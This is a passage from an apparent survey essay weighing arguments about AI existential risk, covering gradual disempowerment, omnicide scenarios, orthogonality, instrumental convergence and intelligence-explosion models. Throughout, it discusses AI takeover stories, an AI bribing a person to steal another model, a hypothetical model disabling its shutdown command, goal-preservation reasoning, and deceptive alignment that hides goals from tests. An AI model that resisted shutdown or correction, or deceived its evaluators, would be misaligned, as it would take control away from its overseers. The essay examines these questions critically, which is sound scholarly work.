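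4. A modest shock arrives, one that a healthier society would have survived.
5. Failures spread from one system to the next, because the systems depend on each other, and feedback makes them worse.
6. Civilization collapses and cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh keeps the existing definition of existential catastrophe. Both hypotheses end in extinction or unrecoverable decline and differ only in how the world reaches that outcome.

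Kasirzadeh is a little unfair to the older literature, which did consider slow catastrophes. In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops much further, and in a shriek it develops into something far worse than it could have been. In a whimper, an advanced civilization slowly but irrevocably loses the things people value. Bostrom thought near-term choices might determine whether this happened. But the whimpers he described were remote, and included an evolutionary process that wears away human values and a conquest by aliens, whereas Kasirzadeh starts with harms that AI already causes.

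Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that small harms can add up to a collapse is attractive to people who are tired of the quarrel between those who worry about existential risk and those who worry about AI's present harms. She reports that in 2023 Hinton said his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not think were "existentially serious". If she is right, Hinton separated the two sets of concerns too sharply.

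The difficult part is getting from the fifth step to the sixth, because societies have often broken down and humanity has so far always recovered. Bostrom called even the world wars and the Black Death "mere ripples" from the perspective of the species. An accumulative story therefore has to explain why this collapse would be permanent. Survivors might be unable to rebuild without easily accessible resources, or a regime with powerful surveillance might take over during the chaos. Kasirzadeh also hypothesizes that harms build up past critical thresholds, but she leaves evaluating those thresholds to other work. Her hypothesis is hard to test without at least a rough threshold, because almost any amount of social damage would be compatible with it.

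The term can also be stretched too far. Almost anything could start a chain of events that ends in disaster, as in Greaves's example of helping someone across the road. If that were enough, every harm would be an existential risk and the term would be meaningless. A sensible rule would be that a present harm contributes to existential risk only if it predictably makes an irreversible outcome more likely. Disinformation that stops governments from responding to a pandemic could well meet that condition. A biased hiring system probably wouldn't, although it would still be unjust and worth fixing.

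The accumulative hypothesis doesn't stretch the term too far when used that way. It also exposes a gap in some of the definitions. Suppose twenty disruptions in a row each destroy 10% of the remaining expected value. Together they destroy about 88% of the original expected value, but none of them comes close to Greaves's 50% threshold. The natural solution seems to be to treat the whole sequence as a single event, but Ord explicitly excludes combinations of events that are merely "bad in sum". He could reply that recovery must still become impossible at some moment, and perhaps it does, though people living through that moment might not notice.

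### Gradual disempowerment

In Kasirzadeh's story, institutions fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a related possibility, that institutions keep working very well but are no longer under human control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) summarizes the idea by saying that humanity might slowly lose control over the large-scale systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture.

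Critch and Tsimerman tell their own story of how this could happen. Language models take over business correspondence, and customers come to prefer them because they are more patient than human staff. Robots become household helpers and then friends, and some countries grant them legal rights. AI systems advise politicians, who all but promise to do whatever the AI recommends, and the economy improves. Later, robots join the workforce as legal persons and AI systems run for office. Humans become a minority of consumers and of voters. Farmland is worth more covered in solar panels than planted with crops, so food runs short and most people starve.

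People accept each of the early changes because it makes their lives better, and by the time they object, they have nothing to bargain with. Governments and companies have usually had to take some account of ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Machines that could fill all of these roles would remove that need, even if no machine had the goal of harming anyone.

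The details of the story are open to doubt. It requires voters to give robots voting rights, or something close to them, and governments to then let their citizens starve. A country that reserved political rights for humans might avoid that outcome. But the worry about bargaining power doesn't depend on robots voting, because officials could ignore the public under existing laws if they no longer needed it.

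The case in which humanity lives comfortably but has lost control over its future raises the question of how bad that loss would be in itself. Under a broad definition, the loss may already be an existential catastrophe if control over the future is valuable enough, whereas under the extinction-only definition it is at most a stage on the way to one.

### Five ways to kill nearly everyone

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories because people who hear that AI might cause human extinction often ask, "But how?" They use the word "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans, and they sort such events by who, if anyone, intends to kill. There are five categories:

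- **Nobody.** People die as a side effect of industrial progress, as in the story about farmland.
- **States.** Countries hand their defences to drone fleets with fixed "red lines". One violation sets off an automatic response, which crosses another line, and the fighting grows into a world war that nobody manages to stop.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies become self-sufficient and end up at war with governments. One company releases a pathogen and tries to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the negotiations fail.
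- **Individuals.** A small group that wants humanity dead rehearses the attack in a realistic simulation until the plan works, and then carries it out.
- **AI.** A social media system that has picked up a humanlike desire to survive bribes an employee of another company to steal a more capable AI for it. The two systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots.

A scenario that fits several categories goes into whichever comes first on the list. Intent to kill only some people is enough if nearly everyone dies as a result, much as the law holds a murderer responsible for bystanders killed in the attack.

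Every possible omnicide falls into one of these categories, because either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. That is true by logic alone, so it isn't evidence of how likely any category is. The stories aren't forecasts either. Each is improbable, as any long chain of specific events is.

Sorting by responsible party is still useful, because the distinction between misuse and misaligned AI has no obvious place for a disaster that doesn't result from anyone's goals. The taxonomy also shows how narrow some objections are. Proof that AI systems will never aim to kill anyone would address only one of the five categories. The categories also call for different precautions. A treaty that kept humans in charge of military escalation might prevent the drone war, but it would do nothing about a small group with a virus.

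Intent is an unreliable basis for classification when an AI does the killing. In the usual argument about misaligned AI, a system takes resources that people need, without any hostility towards them. Critch and Tsimerman see an intent to kill when AI systems harvest human bodies for materials and fuel, but not when machines use up the farmland. Many scenarios would fall between these two cases.

Omnicide also differs from existential catastrophe. It includes a disaster that kills 99% of people, even if the survivors recover, but excludes permanent tyranny. It also excludes extinction through falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman set aside because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

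In their AI story, the humans who survive the takeover and a global war lead pleasant lives for a time but have no control. Many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to keep them calm. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, none has happened yet. But the AI systems are building an economy that doesn't need people, and the survivors can no longer find this out.

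## Would a capable AI have goals that endanger people?

Critch and Tsimerman's AI story begins with a social media system that has acquired a humanlike desire to survive. Many people stop believing the story there because they don't see how software could desire anything.

### Does an AI need wants?

Gowers used to make this objection. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, who had been looking for a well-known scientist to press him on why people like Hinton were so worried. Gowers's main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was not at all clear an AI would have any. The recording never appeared, probably, he thinks, because his arguments were too elementary to interest Yudkowsky. (He also had trouble with his sound.)

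In his account, from October 2026, he says he had avoided the subject for years, partly because he feared what would follow. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Joining the advisory panel made him decide to think harder. He then learned some disturbing details of the Hugging Face hack and read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day. He does not describe a single argument that changed his mind, and he remains very uncertain about the risk.

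The standard reply to the objection that AI systems don't want anything is that their behaviour is enough to make them dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary." Stockfish will find the moves that beat a human opponent either way. Similarly, a system that reliably steered events towards some outcome, and found ways around people's attempts to stop it, would be dangerous even if it felt nothing.

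The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* calls this a retreat by people who predict that AI will have malign intentions and then say that intentions are irrelevant. The essay argues that whether an AI wants anything matters for predicting what it will do.

The essay has a point about prediction, though consciousness may not be what matters. The chess program Stockfish counters every threat on the board but does nothing to stop its opponent from unplugging the computer. Someone who knew only that it "behaves as if it wants to win" could easily predict that it would try to prevent this. Knowing that a system pursues an outcome therefore helps predict its behaviour only in situations where it keeps pursuing that outcome. To endanger humanity, an AI would have to keep pursuing an outcome across a very wide range of situations, which would include noticing that people are about to interfere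 and acting to stop them. It would not need to be conscious to do that, but it would need to be far less narrow than Stockfish.

Some sceptics doubt that AI systems will develop goals that endanger people. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers the title question of *What Does AI Want?* in its subtitle, with "nothing much". He is replying to a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that warned about "Evolvable AI". Evolution gave animals their drive to survive without anyone designing it, so it is reasonable to debate whether something similar could happen to software. But the usual argument for AI risk doesn't depend on evolution. It requires only that a system capable enough to be dangerous could have a goal that people would hate.

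### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this requirement hides a mistake. They reduce the standard case to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The singularity claim: people could realistically end up building superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
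3. Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid even if each sentence in it is true. (Banks lend money, and the Thames has two banks, but the Thames does not lend money.)

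The obvious way to fix the argument is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both. If both premises are about general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that as a wasted life. A system that greatly exceeded people in every domain should be able to do the same, so a defender of the thesis would have to explain why it wouldn't.

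If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. A Go program can be superhuman at achieving its goal without threatening anybody. To become a threat, it would have to look beyond the game and recognize that it runs on electricity, that people can cut the supply, and that those people could be bribed or killed. Müller and Cannon compare the Go program to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the system that looks beyond the game to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a system that can widen its view like a general would not also question whether its goal is worth pursuing.

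Müller and Cannon illustrate the question with an imaginary super-version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. People worried about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second.

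They do not conclude that AI is safe. They say that a very capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and that they may have missed a sound argument.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about its final goal, but asks what standard it would use to judge that goal.

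Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by how many paper clips each would produce, because making paper clips is still its goal when it chooses. In most situations, keeping that goal will produce more paper clips, so an AI that reflects competently will keep it. But if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paper clip unless the first AI changed its goal, and promised to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips if it did, then changing would be the best way to get paper clips.

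This also lets Häggström explain the line between the Go system's thoughts. The system can consider whether killing all humans would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement that it would be bad is false, and a more intelligent system should be better at rejecting false statements. If "bad" instead means something like "violates the Ten Commandments", the system can work out that the statement is true and still have no reason to care.

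His argument seems right about the examples. In one of Müller and Cannon's illustrations of stepping back from a goal, an adult lets a child win at chess. The adult already cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began, and is putting a minor goal below that more important one rather than giving up a final goal. A system with no more important goal might not step back in this way.

But Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would compel it to act accordingly. The paper-clip system would then give up its goal. He calls this combination of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also concedes that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Even if the Tall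 Order is true, people might not be safe, because if the true morality is to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that such a path could settle almost anywhere, whereas the Tall Order implies that every path ends at the same point. One possibility in between is that paths tend to settle at one of a few points, some good for people and some not. An AI's starting goal would then matter a great deal but wouldn't have to be exactly right.

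Bales and colleagues answer Müller and Cannon by appealing to history. Many generally intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity and never had the change of heart that reflection is supposed to bring. If that combination is common in humans, it is hard to see why it would be rare in AI.

The repaired argument is valid if "intelligence" means skill at achieving goals across a wide range of situations, including those in which people try to interfere, because the word then has the same meaning in both premises. The argument concludes only that there could be an AI that people cannot control and that has a goal fatal to them. I. J. Good's 1965 condition that the machine be "docile enough" already allowed for this possibility.

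The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals does not show that a capable AI would have a substantial probability of having goals that endanger people. It leaves open how often each combination would occur, just as the fact that a coin can land on its edge doesn't show how often it will. Häggström argues that nobody can be certain of the Tall Order, so the risk is not zero. That is true but weak, since almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. He says he doesn't mean a tiny probability, but his reasons for that are in other work.

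Another gap in the argument is that few possible goals are about harming people. An AI that makes paper clips is dangerous only if it would also go after resources that people need, or try to stop them from switching it off. The argument therefore depends heavily on instrumental convergence.

### Useful to have is not the same as worth pursuing

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom reasons that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separate these two claims. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance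 of failure.

An AI could also have a goal that seeking power wouldn't serve. If its only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources and improving its own mind would just delay the milk. A defender might answer that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence, so it would be more willing to accept them. Gallow responds that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. Anyone who takes the orthogonality thesis seriously should therefore be wary of assuming what an alien mind would consider a drawback.

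Nathaniel Sharadin raises a related difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments like Bostrom's depend on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin examines whether philosophers' existing accounts would support these arguments. On probabilistic accounts, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about. Whether gathering resources promotes a goal then depends on what one compares it with. In the milk example, earning some money first makes getting the milk more likely than doing nothing would, but makes getting it soon less likely than walking straight to the shop would.

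It may also be a mistake to include self-improvement on the usual list of convergent means. Bales and colleagues mention an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI that couldn't control the goals of its improved successor would have the same reason to hesitate to create it that people have now.

### A small decision

Several writers have tried to replace intuition with mathematics. The main result in favour of convergence comes from Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from state to state and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

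For example, suppose an AI system can either let its operators switch it off now, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose one of three projects, B, C or D. Nobody knows anything about its goal, so each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, and three of them require staying on, so the probability that the system prefers to stay on is 3/4. With *n* projects, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91% for ten projects. This result doesn't assume that the system fears being switched off. For any assignment of values that makes A the best outcome, swapping A's value with that of B, C or D makes staying on better. The theorem relies on roughly this symmetry.

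Small changes to the example make a large difference. Suppose staying on has a cost *c*, perhaps because the system would have to deceive its operators and might fail. Staying on is then worthwhile only if the best project beats A by more than *c*, and the probability of that is

$$\frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$$

At a cost of 0.3, this is about 45%, so the system would more probably let the operators switch it off.

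Or suppose staying on carries no penalty, but the operators pick the project by drawing lots. The system then has to compare A with the average of B, C and D. The probability that it prefers to stay on is exactly 50%, because extra possible outcomes don't make staying on more attractive to an agent that can't choose between them.

Finally, suppose the developers have successfully trained the system to value doing what its operators ask, and the operators ask it to shut down. A then has the highest value, whether there are three projects or three million. So an agent tends to keep its options open when it will get to choose among them, gives up little by keeping them, and has a goal that is effectively random. Anyone arguing that AI would be dangerous has to show that conditions like these would hold for real systems.

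### What the critics prove

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's goals would be random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be. He asks which choices she is likely to make if that function is drawn at random from all the possible ones. In his weak sense, an act is a convergent means if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if all the available acts were equally likely.

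Gallow finds that a rational agent has three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or improving its own mind. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

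The example shows the bias towards more choices. The agent has four complete plans (switch off, or stay on and do B, C or D), and Gallow says he has proved that an agent who picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is equally likely to prefer each one. Three of the four begin with staying on. But acts that give an agent more choices later are also less predictable, so the bias against leaving things to chance also applies. When a reader of his draft suggested a decision in which the two biases conflict, Gallow said in a comment on *Instrumental Convergence?* that he had no idea which would be stronger.

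Having more choices is also different from surviving, or from having more power in any ordinary sense. An AI that hid forever in a bunker would survive with almost no choices. An AI could also gain many choices without taking any away from people, for example by learning more mathematics.

The weak point in this analysis is its assumption that desires are random. Gallow lets the value of each possible world vary independently of all the others, so an agent could love a world with a billion paper clips and hate an otherwise identical world with a billion and one. Real goals are presumably more regular. If an agent cares about the number of something, resources will help it in a great many situations, and a theorem about patternless desires won't show this. Gallow has invited people who dislike his way of assigning probabilities to propose a better one. That seems a fair challenge to those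 who argue from the vastness of the space of possible minds, because they too have to say how likely the different parts of that space are.

Turner and colleagues' theorem has similar limits. It concerns optimal policies, meaning perfect ones, and it counts reward functions. Developers use reward functions in training, but the trained system need not have the reward as its goal. Alex Turner himself later wrote that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception. On his account, reward adjusts a system's inner workings during training, and what the system ends up aiming at, if anything, is a separate question. Thorstad argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

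Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He formalizes power-seeking in an abstract framework from decision theory and concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he cautions that the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, knowing that an AI will seek power isn't enough to predict whether it will choose to gain a large sum of money or make an ally of a head of government.

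*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument that AI agents would disempower humanity while acquiring power. A weak version, on which many agents would prefer a few more options if they gave up nothing to get them, is easy to accept, but it falls far short of showing that an agent would try to overpower humanity.

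The critics have a good case against the claim that a capable AI would have dangerous goals by default. They haven't shown that such an AI wouldn't endanger people, and mostly don't claim to have. Bales and colleagues also note that people might deliberately give an AI the goal of gaining power, in which case the risk wouldn't depend on a theorem about the goals AIs tend to have.

### Would an AI protect its goal?

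Keeping one's goal has the most support of all the supposed convergent means. Häggström's reply depends on it, and Gallow finds a bias towards it even when desires are random. It also matters a great deal in practice, because developers who notice that an AI has a bad goal will want to change it.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. Suppose an AI has the goal of proving theorems on Monday, changes it overnight to growing tomatoes, and proves nothing on Tuesday. On Monday it was pursuing the goal it had, and on Tuesday it no longer has that goal, so it can't be failing to pursue it. If being instrumentally rational means taking the means to the goals one has at the time, it is hard to say when the AI went wrong.

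A commenter on the paper's LessWrong discussion page replied that this looks like a debate over words. The agents to be afraid of are those that care about something in the way that Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him want to kill, because he cared about whether killings happened and not just about acting on whatever desires he had at the time. Another passage in the discussion puts this as a formula for what such an agent tries to maximize:

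$$E\left[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\right]$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the world at time *t*, *t₀* is the present, and *V<sub>t₀</sub>* is the agent's present way of valuing states. The agent adds up the expected value of all future states by its present standards. It will resist a change to those standards because it would then steer towards a future it now considers worse.

This probably explains why Gallow reaches a different conclusion from Southan and colleagues. Gallow's agent has desires about how the whole world turns out, including what happens after any change of desires, so she usually does better by protecting her desires. The timing problem shows that an agent can be rational without having that concern for the future. The passage with the formula suggests that people will probably build AIs that have it, because humans roughly have it and nobody has a good plan for making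 very useful AIs without it. That prediction about engineering could be wrong.

### The goals that training produces

Many of these arguments concern what an AI would do with an arbitrary goal. But developers don't choose goals at random, and Bales and colleagues stress the importance of which goals future systems will actually have, given their developers' intentions and training methods. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists what she calls gaps, where the argument doesn't settle this question, and adds that some can probably be filled.

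One gap is that "goal-directed" can describe very different machines. A perfect utility maximizer, at one extreme, always takes whatever action does most for its goal, so it would have a reason to control anything that gave it leverage. A thermostat is at the other extreme. Grace imagines improving the thermostat step by step until it opens windows, then renovates the house, and eventually builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Systems between the extremes, which she calls "pseudo-agents", push towards an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. A household robot made of a huge number of reflexes ("if in the hallway, move north") could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to keep it tidy.

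Joe Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are very useful for complex tasks, so developers might build them on purpose or produce them by accident in training. Eric Drexler disagrees, and thinks it is both possible and desirable to build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. Grace accepts that there is economic pressure towards goals but thinks it may stop well short of maximizers, because customers won't want them if they tend to cause damage whenever their goal is slightly wrong. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

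That argument has held up only partly. In one of the futures she described, customers mostly wanted systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and don't try to bring anything about. By the summer of 2026, though, AI companies were building and testing agents that pursued tasks over many steps, and some of those agents had hacked other organizations. But an agent that works hard at its task can still be a pseudo-agent, so demand for agents doesn't show that customers want maximizers.

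Coherence arguments give another reason to expect maximizers. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Someone could repeatedly trade with it in a circle, charging a little for each improvement, until it had paid a lot and held the fruit it started with. A system that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Grace agrees that there is some pressure towards coherence, but the system has to correct its preferences while it is still incoherent, so the correction can fail. If this system notices the conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so the circle remains. She thinks such failures are probably rarer than successes, though she isn't sure. How strong the pressure is, and how much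 coherence a catastrophe would require, are empirical questions.

Grace also doubts that a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous. Human values vary from person to person, and an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse a ruler than some human. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component such as boredom could produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. Omitting a component is a typical mistake when someone writes down values from memory, but not when a system learns from many examples.

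The analogy holds only in part, because people can see whether a generated face has a nose but can't inspect a system's goal directly. Developers see only behaviour, and a system could behave well in training for the wrong reasons. Grace herself acknowledges that a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share its developers' goal could have almost any goal. So her optimism about small errors depends on training not producing such systems.

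Grace's remaining point is that taking over the world is a slow way to achieve almost anything, so only an AI that gives considerable weight to the distant future would have a reason to try. Similarly, a person who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the afternoon raising money to invest in better chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, and developers may see little profit in training AI to look further than their customers do. Grace leaves open whether training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones. But an AI that could take over in a few years wouldn't need to plan a century ahead, so how much protection short horizons offer depends on how capable the AI is.

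### What tests can and cannot show

Gallow thinks that understanding the dangers will take "less speculation and more careful empirical work". Researchers can observe what systems do, and Bales and colleagues cite several studies, the latest from 2023, of whether existing systems display the behaviours that instrumental convergence predicts. But it is difficult to infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

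In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give a model a long task and let it discover that an operator will shut it down halfway through. The model disables the shutdown command and finishes. Three explanations fit this result. The model might have done so because shutdown would have stopped it from finishing, as instrumental convergence predicts. It might have learned in training that finishing tasks earns reward and that obstacles should be removed, without any view about its own survival. Or it might have been continuing a kind of story common in its training data, in which the computer refuses to be switched off. An operator might find the behavior alarming under all three explanations.

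Further tests can partly separate these explanations. If the model also resists shutdown after it has finished its task, the task isn't the reason. If the resistance disappears when researchers state plainly that the operator's command takes priority, the model was probably misjudging what people wanted. If models with very different tasks all resist, in realistic settings that don't resemble a film plot, the case for convergence becomes much stronger.

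The Hugging Face hack is strong evidence against the idea that an AI will stick to the kind of problem people set for it, as Stockfish sticks to chess. Müller and Cannon asked how a system built for one kind of problem could consider anything outside it, and this system ended up attacking an outside company during a test. But critics say its handlers had encouraged the behaviour, and trying hard to pass an assigned test isn't the same as having a lasting goal of its own. The hack doesn't show that the system would have pursued the same end the following week, on a different task, or if it meant being shut down.

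Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret too. A model that never resists shutdown may have no goal that shutdown would frustrate, or it may have one but not be capable enough to act on it. If deceptive alignment is possible, it may also be capable enough to recognize the test and hide its goal. Results from today's models are therefore weaker evidence about more capable systems, including the far more capable ones that the argument for existential risk is about.

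## Could AI become powerful enough to end humanity?

An AI whose goal is fatal to people is dangerous only if it has the power to act on that goal. AI would have to become far more capable than people, and that capability would have to give it enough power over the physical world to kill everyone. Someone can accept either step and reject the other, for example by expecting superintelligence within a few years but doubting that it could kill everyone on every continent.

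### Chalmers's defence of explosive growth

Good's loop, in which AI systems design better AI systems, explains how AI could keep improving but not how fast. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to account for the speed with the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, an AI built by people and 10% more intelligent than them could build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. His evidence was that small differences in design ability between people seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

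Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that the pattern would continue through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee greater design ability.

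Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human-level general intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow, because it would have to be so large. Chalmers imagined a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and other writers require a hundredfold or thousandfold increase. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. In Bostrom's much faster model, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes only 17.9 months, and the curve rises towards infinity at month 18.

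### A simple growth model

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI. Each time their capability doubles, two things change. The next doubling may need more research than the last, by a factor *d*, and the AI systems get better at research, by a factor *a*. If *T* is the time one doubling takes, the next one takes

$$T_{\text{next}} = \frac{d}{a} \times T$$

The table shows how long ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold increase, would take if the first took a year.

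| *d*/*a* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | half as long as the last | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 10% less time than the last | 6.5 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 10% more time than the last | 16 years |
| 2 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |

If the ratio is below 1, the model reaches infinity in a finite time, which only means that something outside the model would have to stop the growth. If the ratio is above 1, progress keeps slowing down. An explosion can still happen when improvements become steadily harder to find, as long as the AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty.

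Bostrom's model has the same structure. He divides "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving AI, by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, going from 2 units to 4 takes twice as much effort as going from 1 to 2. An AI that is twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort, so the ratio is 1 and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, under which hardware capacity has doubled about every two years (he uses 18 months, to include better software). If roughly constant effort produced those doublings, each extra unit must have become easier to add.

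### Thorstad's five arguments

Thorstad first argues that a long period of accelerating growth would be extraordinary, so those who predict one need extraordinary evidence, and extending a recent curve isn't enough. In 1960, when world population was growing faster and faster, a famous model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

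He then compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

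Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law. The effort needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so Bostrom was wrong to treat it as constant. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, but the figure alone doesn't show that. There were about 21 doublings in those years, so each needed only about 14% more effort than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the researchers' ability, *d*/*a* would have been about 0.57, and progress would have been explosive. If each had made them only 5% better, the ratio would have been about 1.09, and progress would have slowed. The human researchers who produced Moore's law didn't double in ability every two years, so we can use their record to estimate *d* but not *a*.

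The argument that bears on *a* is about how much extra computing power improves performance. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people believe.

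That is a good reply to anyone who equates intelligence with hardware, but whether progress is linear depends on the unit of measurement. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in Elo, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither unit is obviously the right measure of the ability to design AI.

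Bottlenecks could also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. AI systems might write software very quickly and still have to wait for mines, chip factories and power stations. Finally, Thorstad argues that resources and physical laws eventually halt rapid growth. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and a circuit can take only so much energy without overheating.

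Bostrom suggested other ways for AI to improve quickly, such as training a system on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that people already have the Library of Congress, and it has helped them only to a limited extent. Bostrom also thought that a single clever insight about software might be enough. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but says Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely.

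These arguments weaken the case for an explosion considerably. They don't show that the ratio is above 1, and Thorstad doesn't claim to have ruled out an explosion. His evidence also comes mostly from human research on drugs, crops and chips, because there was little AI research by AI systems to study when he wrote.

### What would count as evidence of an explosion

AI's share of the work at an AI company is a weaker guide to how much it speeds up research than people might assume. Suppose programming takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team as a whole then works only about 1.8 times faster, even if AI writes every line of code, because most of its time now goes to deciding which experiments to run, waiting for computers to run them and working out what the results mean.

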